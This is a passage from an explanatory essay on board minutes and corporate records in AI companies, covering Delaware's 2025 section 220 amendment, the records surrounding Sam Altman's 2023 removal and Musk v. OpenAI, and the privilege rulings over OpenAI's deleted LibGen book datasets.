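Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records". Judges usually ordered companies to hand over minutes and board papers, but in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed access to emails and texts in the circumstances of that case, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). The law firm Morris James (2026) says access to such informal material was already the exception under the old law. An amendment signed in March 2025 turned the usual practice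 into a fixed list. The table shows the main categories now in the Delaware Code.

| Records | How far back | What the shareholder must show |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions | No limit stated | A proper purpose, and records specifically related to it |
| Papers given to directors in connection with the board's actions | No limit stated | The same |
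| Minutes of shareholder meetings, general communications to shareholders, annual financial statements | Three years | The same |
| Substitutes for minutes or annual accounts that do not exist | Not stated | Also that they are necessary and essential |
| Any other specific record, such as an email | Not stated | Also a compelling need, with clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary and essential |

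The last row shows the largest change. Shareholders who wanted emails previously had to show only that the emails were more likely than not to be essential, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) explains. They now need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, and have to meet it without having seen the emails.

The amended law sets no time limit on board minutes, but a shareholder may not get all of them. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, one of the first rulings on that law, magistrate Christian Wright (2025) noted that the category was "unbounded by time" and ordered three years' worth, because that period covered the conduct in question.

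The same ruling covers companies that have no minutes. Robert Moran was the largest outside shareholder of Unation, an events website, and had been its chief executive. He said its chairman had withheld information about its finances from him, and after resigning he demanded twelve categories of records. Unation refused and then failed to defend the lawsuit. Wright reasoned that a company that withholds minutes and accounts from its own chief executive probably doesn't have them. He therefore ordered Unation to produce their "functional equivalent", including documents that reflected the board's deliberations and decisions. Under his test, as summarized in Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*, a substitute must contain substantially the same information as the missing record and let a reasonable reader learn substantially the same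 things.

At some companies, such substitutes could well include directors' emails, so a board that keeps no minutes may lose some of the protection the amendment gave it. How far this goes is unclear, because the provision applies when a company "does not have any of" the listed records, and a company with minutes of most meetings could argue that one gap doesn't trigger it. For Boeing's optional call, the obvious substitute would be the talking points, which contain management's side of the conversation but not the directors' questions.

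This makes formal minutes more important than they were when Marchand sued. If the Boeing shareholders made their demand today, they would get the minutes and many of the board papers fairly easily, but would have to meet the higher standard to see Collins's emails. A judge might then have to decide, almost entirely from the official record, whether the case could go on. Directors could use full minutes to end a weak claim early, but would have little else to rely on if the minutes were empty. The amendment doesn't change ordinary discovery, so emails still come out if the lawsuit survives.

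### What good minutes contain

Delaware law does not prescribe what minutes must contain, but the two cases indicate what a judge will look for. Suppose the developer's board had met on Friday to review the release. Its minutes should record that it discussed the biological test and the proposal to release the model anyway. Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit but not the bad tests, so the minutes should also list the papers the developer's directors received and who presented them. A reader can then tell whether the directors saw the unfavourable score or only an encouraging summary.

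The minutes should also summarize what the directors asked and how managers answered. Zurn repeatedly criticized Boeing's board for accepting assurances without pressing for more. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, the minutes described market share and competition with Airbus. According to three people who were there, no director asked about the safety of fitting larger engines. Directors may generally rely in good faith on officers and outside experts, so they also need a record of whom they relied on and for what.

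Finally, the minutes should record the decision, any conditions attached to it, and any dissent. Under Delaware law, directors can escape liability for an unlawful dividend by having their dissent entered in the minutes. Nothing similar protects a director who opposes an unsafe release, but a recorded objection would be good evidence that the director did not ignore the danger.

Lawyers generally want minutes to be short. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) advises boards to treat condensed, approved minutes as the only official record, and not to keep a word-for-word transcript or a near-complete AI summary as well. Keeping two versions invites the accusation that someone "sanitized" the minutes, and directors may speak less freely if they expect their words to be read back in court. Patrick Meson adds on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a transcript preserves asides that a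 careful minute-taker would leave out. Lawyers also commonly advise against attributing remarks to named directors, and prefer to put legal advice in a separate passage that the company can withhold as privileged.

This advice is sound on transcripts, but boards can take it too far. Minutes that say only that the board approved the release "after discussion" avoid embarrassing quotations but omit what a later reader would need. Without naming or quoting anyone, the minutes could record that a director proposed waiting two weeks for a repeat test, that the majority preferred to release with extra monitoring, and why.

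### Can a board stage its minutes?

If judges rely so heavily on minutes, a board has an incentive to write them for the judge. Its lawyers could add "safety" to every agenda, allot it fifteen minutes and record that the directors "engaged in robust discussion". Companies do write such records late and with an audience in mind. Netsmart's committee, for example, approved minutes for ten meetings in one sitting.

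Courts have some defences against this. Boeing's directors pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", and to plant visits and briefings on the plane's certification. Zurn looked at the purpose of the briefings, concluded that they were mostly about production schedules and revenue, and dismissed the references to safety as taglines. Judges can also compare minutes with other documents. Duane Morris's *Another “Minute About Minutes”* (2026) reports that two recent Chancery opinions found critical discrepancies between boards' minutes and their proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote.

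It is also hard to fake convincing minutes without doing some of the oversight they describe. If the board papers contain no real test results, the record will look like Boeing's. If they do, the minutes prove that the directors were warned, and the directors must then respond or risk a claim that they ignored a warning from their own reporting system.

A more serious weakness is that the law requires very little. Strine said the court was judging only whether the board had made a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, not how well the system worked. He cited a case against the directors of General Motors that was dismissed, even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, because a system for reporting risk to the board existed and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. A developer's board could therefore hold quarterly safety meetings, receive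 accurate but unhelpful summaries, minute them honestly and be safe from liability. Good minutes are strong evidence that a board had a process but much weaker evidence that it used its judgement well.

### Would model safety count as mission critical?

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's operating business took the same form in October 2025, under the control of a non-profit foundation. Alphabet, which owns Google, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules do not directly govern those two.

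The duty of oversight and section 220 apply to public benefit corporations as they do to other Delaware companies. Only shareholders with a minimum stake, generally 2% of the shares, can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, but that minimum does not apply to ordinary oversight claims. The duty and section 220 also apply to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. Blue Bell was private, and Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* warned that the ruling would make things harder for the boards of other private companies. A non-profit without shareholders is different because nobody can make a shareholder's demand under section 220. The OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 governed such a non-profit.

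Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided whether model safety is mission critical. The case that it is mission critical is strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic, because models are nearly their whole business, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. Anthropic's charter also names the responsible development of AI as its public benefit. The case is harder to make for Alphabet, though still possible. Boeing had four business segments, and commercial airplanes brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017, and Zurn still treated airplane safety as mission critical.

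Directors would have two main replies. The first is that food and aircraft were heavily regulated, which Zurn mentioned alongside the importance of safety. The American laws on frontier models are new and mostly require disclosure, without setting a standard that a model must meet before release. The second is that releasing a model after an inconclusive test is a business risk that companies must be free to take. Delaware judges dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages, though nobody disputed that it had procedures for monitoring risk. The first reply is likely to weaken as the state laws take effect, and a model that helped someone kill fifty people would resemble Blue Bell's listeria outbreak much more than Citigroup's losses. A court would probably treat catastrophic risk as mission critical for a company that mainly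 sells frontier models, but would be less likely to treat everyday errors in a chatbot's answers that way.

California's SB 53 changes the likely form of such a lawsuit by requiring large developers to share employees' protected warnings with officers and directors every quarter. A board that complies can more easily show that it had some reporting system, but it will find it harder to deny having heard a warning, which makes it easier to claim that the board knowingly ignored one.

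The Friday decision could still be missing from the minutes, because executives made it. The tester asked for a repeat in a chat message, which a shareholder could probably obtain before suing only by meeting the highest standard in section 220. Even a briefing to the board might fall outside the statutory list, which covers papers provided "in connection with actions taken" by the directors. If the directors took no action on the briefing, the company could argue that it need not hand it over. The minutes of that meeting would be available either way, so whether a shareholder learned of the inconclusive score might depend on whether the secretary had written it down.

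## The removal of Sam Altman and the records shown in Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within a week. The non-profit they governed had no shareholders who could demand its minutes, and their papers became public through a lawsuit about a different decision. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing because they were relevant to Musk's claims.

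The lawsuit therefore exposed the records of both Altman's dismissal and the founders' move, between 2017 and 2019, from a pure non-profit to a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary.

### What the directors had in writing

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, described gradually losing trust in him. Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman always had an innocuous explanation for such lapses (Fortune, 2024). At the trial in May 2026, she testified that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

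A pattern like that is hard to document because each episode may look minor, and many come down to Altman telling one colleague something that another contradicted. The directors turned for evidence to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow board member. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows how the main document came about. One of the three independent directors, probably Adam D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman.

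Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Musk's lawyers obtained the memo even though it was sent as a disappearing email. This was also a bad way to inform a board, because a director who receives 52 pages of accusations needs to be able to return to them, compare them with other evidence and show later what she relied on.

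Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Some showed contemporaneous documents, including texts between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman, but other accusations rested on her word. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

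OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked whether he had spoken to the people he named. He had not spoken to several of them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". The memo suggested that the directors talk to two particular employees, but he didn't know whether they ever did. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The evidence section of a decision record would have exposed the problem earlier, because someone would have had to note who had witnessed the conduct behind each accusation.

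Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. His lawyers had a copy, and at the deposition they argued with Musk's lawyers over whether anyone had asked for it. At the end of that month the presiding judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld an order to produce it. According to MLex (2025), she noted that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo go through a safety review?

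One part of the memo concerned a decision about the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of OpenAI's main model that the company announced eleven days before the dismissal. Sutskever headed this part "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer.

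In her video testimony, Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She answered "No" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (TechYes, 2026). She had checked with Kwon. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* adds that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

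Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on non-profits, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati did send the model to the safety board, Molo's version is wrong on its most serious point.

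Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, so he could not resolve the conflict. He also realized in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, although he thought he knew when he wrote the memo. Three senior people at the company had argued about a routine fact in the weeks around a release, and reports of the trial still conflict over it.

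A release record of a few lines, written at the time, would have answered most of these questions.

| Question | What witnesses and lawyers offered | Entry that would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Did company rules require a review of this model? | Conflicting accounts of what the legal team thought | The rule, the model version and the name of the person who applied the rule |
| Did the legal team clear the model to skip the review? | Murati's account of separate conversations with Altman and Kwon | Who consulted the lawyers, on what date, and what the company did next |
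| Did the review happen before release? | Murati reportedly ensured that it did; Molo contended that it did not; Sutskever did not know | The dates of the review and the release, with the safety board's decision |
| Did Altman lie or misunderstand? | Murati said that what he told her was untrue | Probably none |

Even with a record, Altman's intentions would have remained a matter of judgement. If Kwon had plainly told Altman that the model needed a review, a note of that advice would have made Murati's accusation much stronger. If Kwon's answer had been ambiguous, the note could have cleared Altman of lying. OpenAI might have withheld the advice as privileged, but it could not have withheld the dates of the review and the release on that ground, because they are facts.

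### The board's statement and the WilmerHale review

The board explained the dismissal in a short public post, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and naming Murati as interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). The directors gave no example of this lack of candor. They wrote that they had reached their conclusion through "a deliberative review process".

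After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, and without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

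WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public post accurately described their decision and reasons. The post called their review deliberative, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's finding that they made no full inquiry, unless the term can cover a hurried review that excluded Altman.

The firm also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo does not necessarily contradict this, because Sutskever complained there that Altman had misled a colleague about the review and did not claim that the model was dangerous. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Schizer's answer at trial points to a weakness in this distinction between management and safety. A chief executive who misleads colleagues about whether a model needs a safety check creates a safety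 problem, even if the model would have passed.

Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Readers also cannot tell from it which of Sutskever's accusations WilmerHale checked or whether any proved false.

It is unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OpenAI's announcement refers to several briefings of the special committee but does not mention a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) assumed that there was one, reporting that the lawyers had submitted it and that OpenAI had chosen to publish only a summary. OpenAI has not made any such report public, and if the firm gave its findings orally, the most detailed account of the dismissal may exist only in its lawyers' notes.

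The WilmerHale review was of little use to OpenAI at trial. Musk asked the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude it, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work. That testimony would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation. She also saw no basis for admitting board resolutions, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. These exhibits did not include a WilmerHale report.

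### A failure of planning or of evidence

Musk contended that the board had caught Altman in the same deceptive conduct that Musk was suing over, while OpenAI's new leadership presented the dismissal as a falling-out. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed.

Another view is that the directors' mistake was strategic and had little to do with paperwork, and Sutskever's testimony supports it. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Yet he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the removal either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. After the removal, executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. That weekend the directors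 also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had suggested it.

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman and a 52-page memo explaining why they should, but they had not told important partners or prepared the staff, and they had no workable plan for what to do if employees sided with him. Better minutes or other documents would not have made up for this lack of preparation.

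Evidence still mattered, because the directors had to persuade people who had never seen the memo. They announced a conclusion about Altman's honesty without giving an example, and they had not checked the example most relevant to OpenAI's mission. If they had interviewed Kwon and written down his answer, they would have had either a dated record to give executives or a reason to wait. Recording objections would also have required someone to write down what could go wrong, including a staff revolt. The strategic explanation accounts better for the board's defeat within five days, but the poor record helps explain why people were still arguing in 2026 about whether the directors had been right.

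### Brockman's journal and the founders' emails

Musk's own claims concerned promises made years earlier. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could expect to raise as a charity. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, a former director who acted as a go-between for Musk, testified about a six-week period in which the founders considered other structures. According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step, then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the job of chief executive. The other founders refused. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI created its commercial subsidiary in 2019.

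Musk maintained that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused his request for an injunction to stop its conversion. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called it a toss-up whether a charitable trust existed, and saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

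Brockman's private journal then came out in discovery. OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, which she could do only if no reasonable jury could side with Musk. She refused on 15 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes how the journal contributed to her letting the fraud claims proceed. In September 2017, Zilis had emailed Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later, Brockman wrote privately that he could not say the founders were committed to the non-profit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". "B-corp" here means a benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025.

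Together, the email and the journal entry could lead a jury to conclude that Musk had received an assurance that Brockman did not mean. The judge held that the question should go to trial, but she did not find that Brockman had lied.

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had made knowingly false promises. OpenAI responded the next day in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), accusing Musk of picking out snippets that read differently in context. It published a longer passage of Musk's 2017 remarks, in which he discussed moving from a non-profit to a b-corp or an ordinary company.

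In that sentence, Brockman may have been admitting that an assurance Musk already had was false, or explaining to himself why he should not give one. The surrounding entries show his mixed feelings about Musk. In one, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*, he wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In another, he recorded that Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong to force Musk out. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Brockman's testimony that he and Sutskever had decided against removing Musk from the board because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally.

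Brockman wrote his journal as events happened and not for a judge, so it was valuable evidence of what he was thinking. It was much weaker evidence of what the founders had decided, because it recorded one person's deliberation while he was still changing his mind. Zilis also took notes, and Lopatto (2026), in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, thought they might be the most important evidence so far. But Zilis had been in a relationship with Musk, which the judge ruled was highly relevant to her credibility.

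Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" or contract after two weeks of testimony. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed. A one-page note stating what the founders had agreed about a for-profit, sent to everyone involved in the summer of 2017, would have settled much of that dispute and made it harder for either side to build a case on a private journal.

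Brockman's journal, which includes his reflections on Musk, also became potential evidence in a separate copyright lawsuit over training data. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce it in that case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such lawsuits.

### A verdict about timing

The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. Three claims went to the nine jurors: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft, an early investor, had aided the breach. The fraud claim, for which the journal had mattered most in January, was not among them. After two hours the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

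Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a non-profit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. The claims' cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar.

Musk had said he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. OpenAI argued that he had known of its plans for years and sued because he could not control the company. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough, or should have, before the deadlines. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for their finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case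 on the spot.

This made the dates of the founders' communications matter more than the candour of Brockman's journal. The OpenAI case suggests that a company changing its structure should record what it tells founders, donors and investors, and when. Such a record could protect the company even if a court never decides whether the change was proper.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the outcome would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his lawsuit was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

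### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's restructuring, which they could challenge because state attorneys general supervise charities. Neither objected, and OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a letter of non-objection.

Under the terms Delaware announced, the non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. The non-profit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

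These terms give an outside authority more notice of a change in OpenAI's structure than of a release. OpenAI would have to notify Delaware before changing who controls it. If its executives faced the Friday decision, the committee could stop them, and the committee's chair would see whatever the directors saw. Delaware's announced terms do not specify what the committee must write down when it allows a release. To find out why the committee allowed one, an attorney general would probably have to open an investigation and ask for documents, and would depend on what people had recorded.

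The restructuring also raised a question about the non-profit's own records. Schizer testified, again on facts that Molo asked him to assume, that the non-profit had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring without adequately evaluating what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the non-profit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. A valuation that the directors had commissioned and discussed before each deal would have answered him better than the stake's value in 2026.

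Gonzalez Rogers excluded the agreements with the attorneys general from the jury's evidence because nobody from either office would testify, so Musk's lawyers could not cross-examine anyone about the negotiations. She also noted a clause in California's memorandum stating that it had "no impact on any other case". OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the two offices, but could not tell the jury the outcome.

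## OpenAI's deleted book datasets and attorney-client privilege

In mid-2022 OpenAI deleted two collections of pirated books that it had used to train its models. Lawyers took part in the decision, and authors who later sued the company spent nearly two years trying to learn why it was made. In their case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, also ordered OpenAI to produce Brockman's journal. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the case led to three rulings on what a company can keep confidential when lawyers help it make a decision.

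In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that hosts pirated copies. OpenAI built two datasets from LibGen material and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI called them Books1 and Books2 and described them only as books from the internet. Staff called them LibGen1 and LibGen2, according to Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025). The plaintiffs, authors suing on behalf of copyright holders generally, accuse OpenAI of choosing the public names to hide the source. They add that these are the only training datasets OpenAI has ever deleted.

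OpenAI admits that it trained models on LibGen material but argues that the training was fair use under copyright law. Its motives matter because a court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it acted in good faith. At the maximum, damages for the 194 works covered by Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) would total about $29 million. A class of copyright holders could claim for far more works, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) put the possible damages in the billions.

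### A reason given and then withdrawn

In March 2024 OpenAI's outside lawyers told the authors that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and had deleted them in mid-2022 "due to their non-use". The lawyers repeated the explanation to the court in April. In January 2025 the authors questioned Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer who testified on OpenAI's behalf. He said that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it.

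In May 2025 OpenAI told Wang that it would not block questions about non-use, so she ordered a second session with Trinh. The authors then asked for all the reasons for the deletion. Three days later OpenAI withdrew its two 2024 documents and substituted versions that left out the phrase about non-use. At the second session, in July, Trinh identified the people involved and the period in which they decided, but on counsel's instructions he would not discuss even non-privileged facts about the reasons. Five days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that they did not believe any non-privileged reasons existed.

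The authors suing OpenAI also say that its original explanation was false because the datasets were still in use when OpenAI deleted them. OpenAI (2025) told Wang that GPT-3.5 was the last model it had trained on LibGen books and that it had removed the datasets a full year before the first lawsuit.

### October 2025: the Slack channel

The first ruling depended on whether staff had been seeking legal advice. OpenAI had withheld every message in a Slack channel where ten people discussed deleting LibGen, claiming the messages were privileged. One of the ten was Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the centre of the later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

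Wang read the messages and ruled on 1 October that most were not privileged. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her finding that they were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". Kwon's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang held that a document's title is not privileged unless the title itself reveals legal advice. *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets* quotes her reminder to OpenAI that a channel does not become privileged just because a lawyer asked for it to be set up.

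The same order covered emails and messages about training and about plans to acquire more books. Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over these messages because the messages did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

Kwon may have had an innocent reason for the new name, such as limiting gossip about a sensitive project. The authors can still tell a jury that a lawyer replaced a name that described the work with one that didn't, and the channel contains no explanation from him.

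### November 2025: waiver

A company can lose privilege through its own conduct, which lawyers call waiver. The most familiar kind occurs when a company relies on legal advice to help its case and then refuses to let its opponent see the advice. On 24 November Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege, and she gave three reasons.

The first was disclosure. If every reason for the deletion was privileged, as OpenAI now maintained, then OpenAI had revealed a privileged reason when it told the authors and the court that it deleted the datasets because of non-use. Wang doubted that the reasons were privileged at all, since privilege does not cover facts, and said the claim "strains credulity," according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

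Her second reason was that OpenAI had made its claims a "moving target". It stated a reason for the deletion, called all its reasons privileged, allowed questions about one of them and then retracted it. Courts sometimes penalize this with a waiver of privilege because opponents can't plan their questions around a claim that keeps changing.

Finally, Wang thought that OpenAI had put its own state of mind at issue. She took its denial of willful infringement as a claim that it had acted in good faith, which the authors could not test without seeing what its lawyers had told it. She said OpenAI could keep its privilege if it gave up its good-faith defence and "any factual arguments in opposition to Class Plaintiffs' allegations of willfulness", as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

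Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 written communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, along with internal references to LibGen that it had withheld as privileged. She also required each of the in-house lawyers involved to testify for two hours. She had already read a sample of the messages and wrote that they were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

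The authors also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. They had to show probable cause that a message itself furthered the crime and that the client meant it to help commit or conceal one. Wang rejected the argument because the alleged crime was the downloading, which had happened years before anyone discussed the deletion. The authors replied that the deletion concealed the crime. They also argued that it was spoliation, but Wang held that OpenAI's uncertainty about whether its conduct was legal did not make the deletion a destruction of evidence.

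Courts do sometimes apply the crime-fraud exception. In September 2025, another judge in the same court applied it against the law firm Reed Smith in a commercial dispute, even though the firm said it had not knowingly taken part in any fraud, as McGuireWoods' *Court Rules That Crime-Fraud Exception Strips Firm's Privilege Claim* (2025) reports.

### February 2026: the ruling overturned

OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge on the case. At a hearing in January, Stein said it was "not a good look" that the company had wavered, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February, Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, found that Wang's order was clearly erroneous or contrary to law on all three grounds. A district judge can set aside a magistrate's discovery order only if it meets that standard.

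The statement that OpenAI had deleted the datasets due to non-use did not reveal any lawyer's advice, he wrote. It was therefore never privileged, and disclosing unprivileged information cannot waive privilege over other information.

He also thought OpenAI's position had been more consistent than Wang had concluded, since it had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers about the deletion. He considered its later statement that there were "no non-privileged reasons" "inartful" and its instruction to Trinh not to discuss non-privileged facts improper, but he thought neither was serious enough to waive the privilege.

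On state of mind, Stein held that a company waives privilege only if it relies on the advice. The authors have to prove willfulness, and OpenAI can deny it without asserting that it believed its conduct was lawful. He contrasted this with a pension fund's lawsuit against Elon Musk, where the defendants had waived privilege by planning to argue that they had consulted counsel and believed in good faith that they had acted lawfully.

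He agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply, partly because OpenAI had since recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the authors. The authors say the copies are incomplete.

After the ruling, the authors had the Slack messages and much of what a decision record would contain, but not the legal advice. OpenAI (2025) listed what it had already disclosed, including who took part in the decision, when and where they discussed it, and how staff removed the data.

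In return, OpenAI gave up a good-faith defence. Its lawyers had told Stein that it would not present one, and he warned that it would risk waiving privilege if it offered testimony that employees believed their activities were lawful. It may still use other facts to dispute willfulness. If the legal advice in 2022 was that the datasets were probably legal but no longer worth the risk of keeping, OpenAI can't use that advice in its defence without giving the authors access to the rest of the legal advice.

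The law firm Sterne Kessler concludes that a company can describe what it did and still protect the advice behind it, which is the safest reading of the ruling. Explaining why the company did it is harder when the reason was the advice itself. An executive who deleted the datasets to free up storage could tell a court so without revealing what a lawyer said, but one who deleted them because counsel told her to could not give her reason without revealing the advice. OpenAI's argument depended on treating non-use as what prompted the discussion instead of its result, and its brief cited a dictionary on the meaning of "due to".

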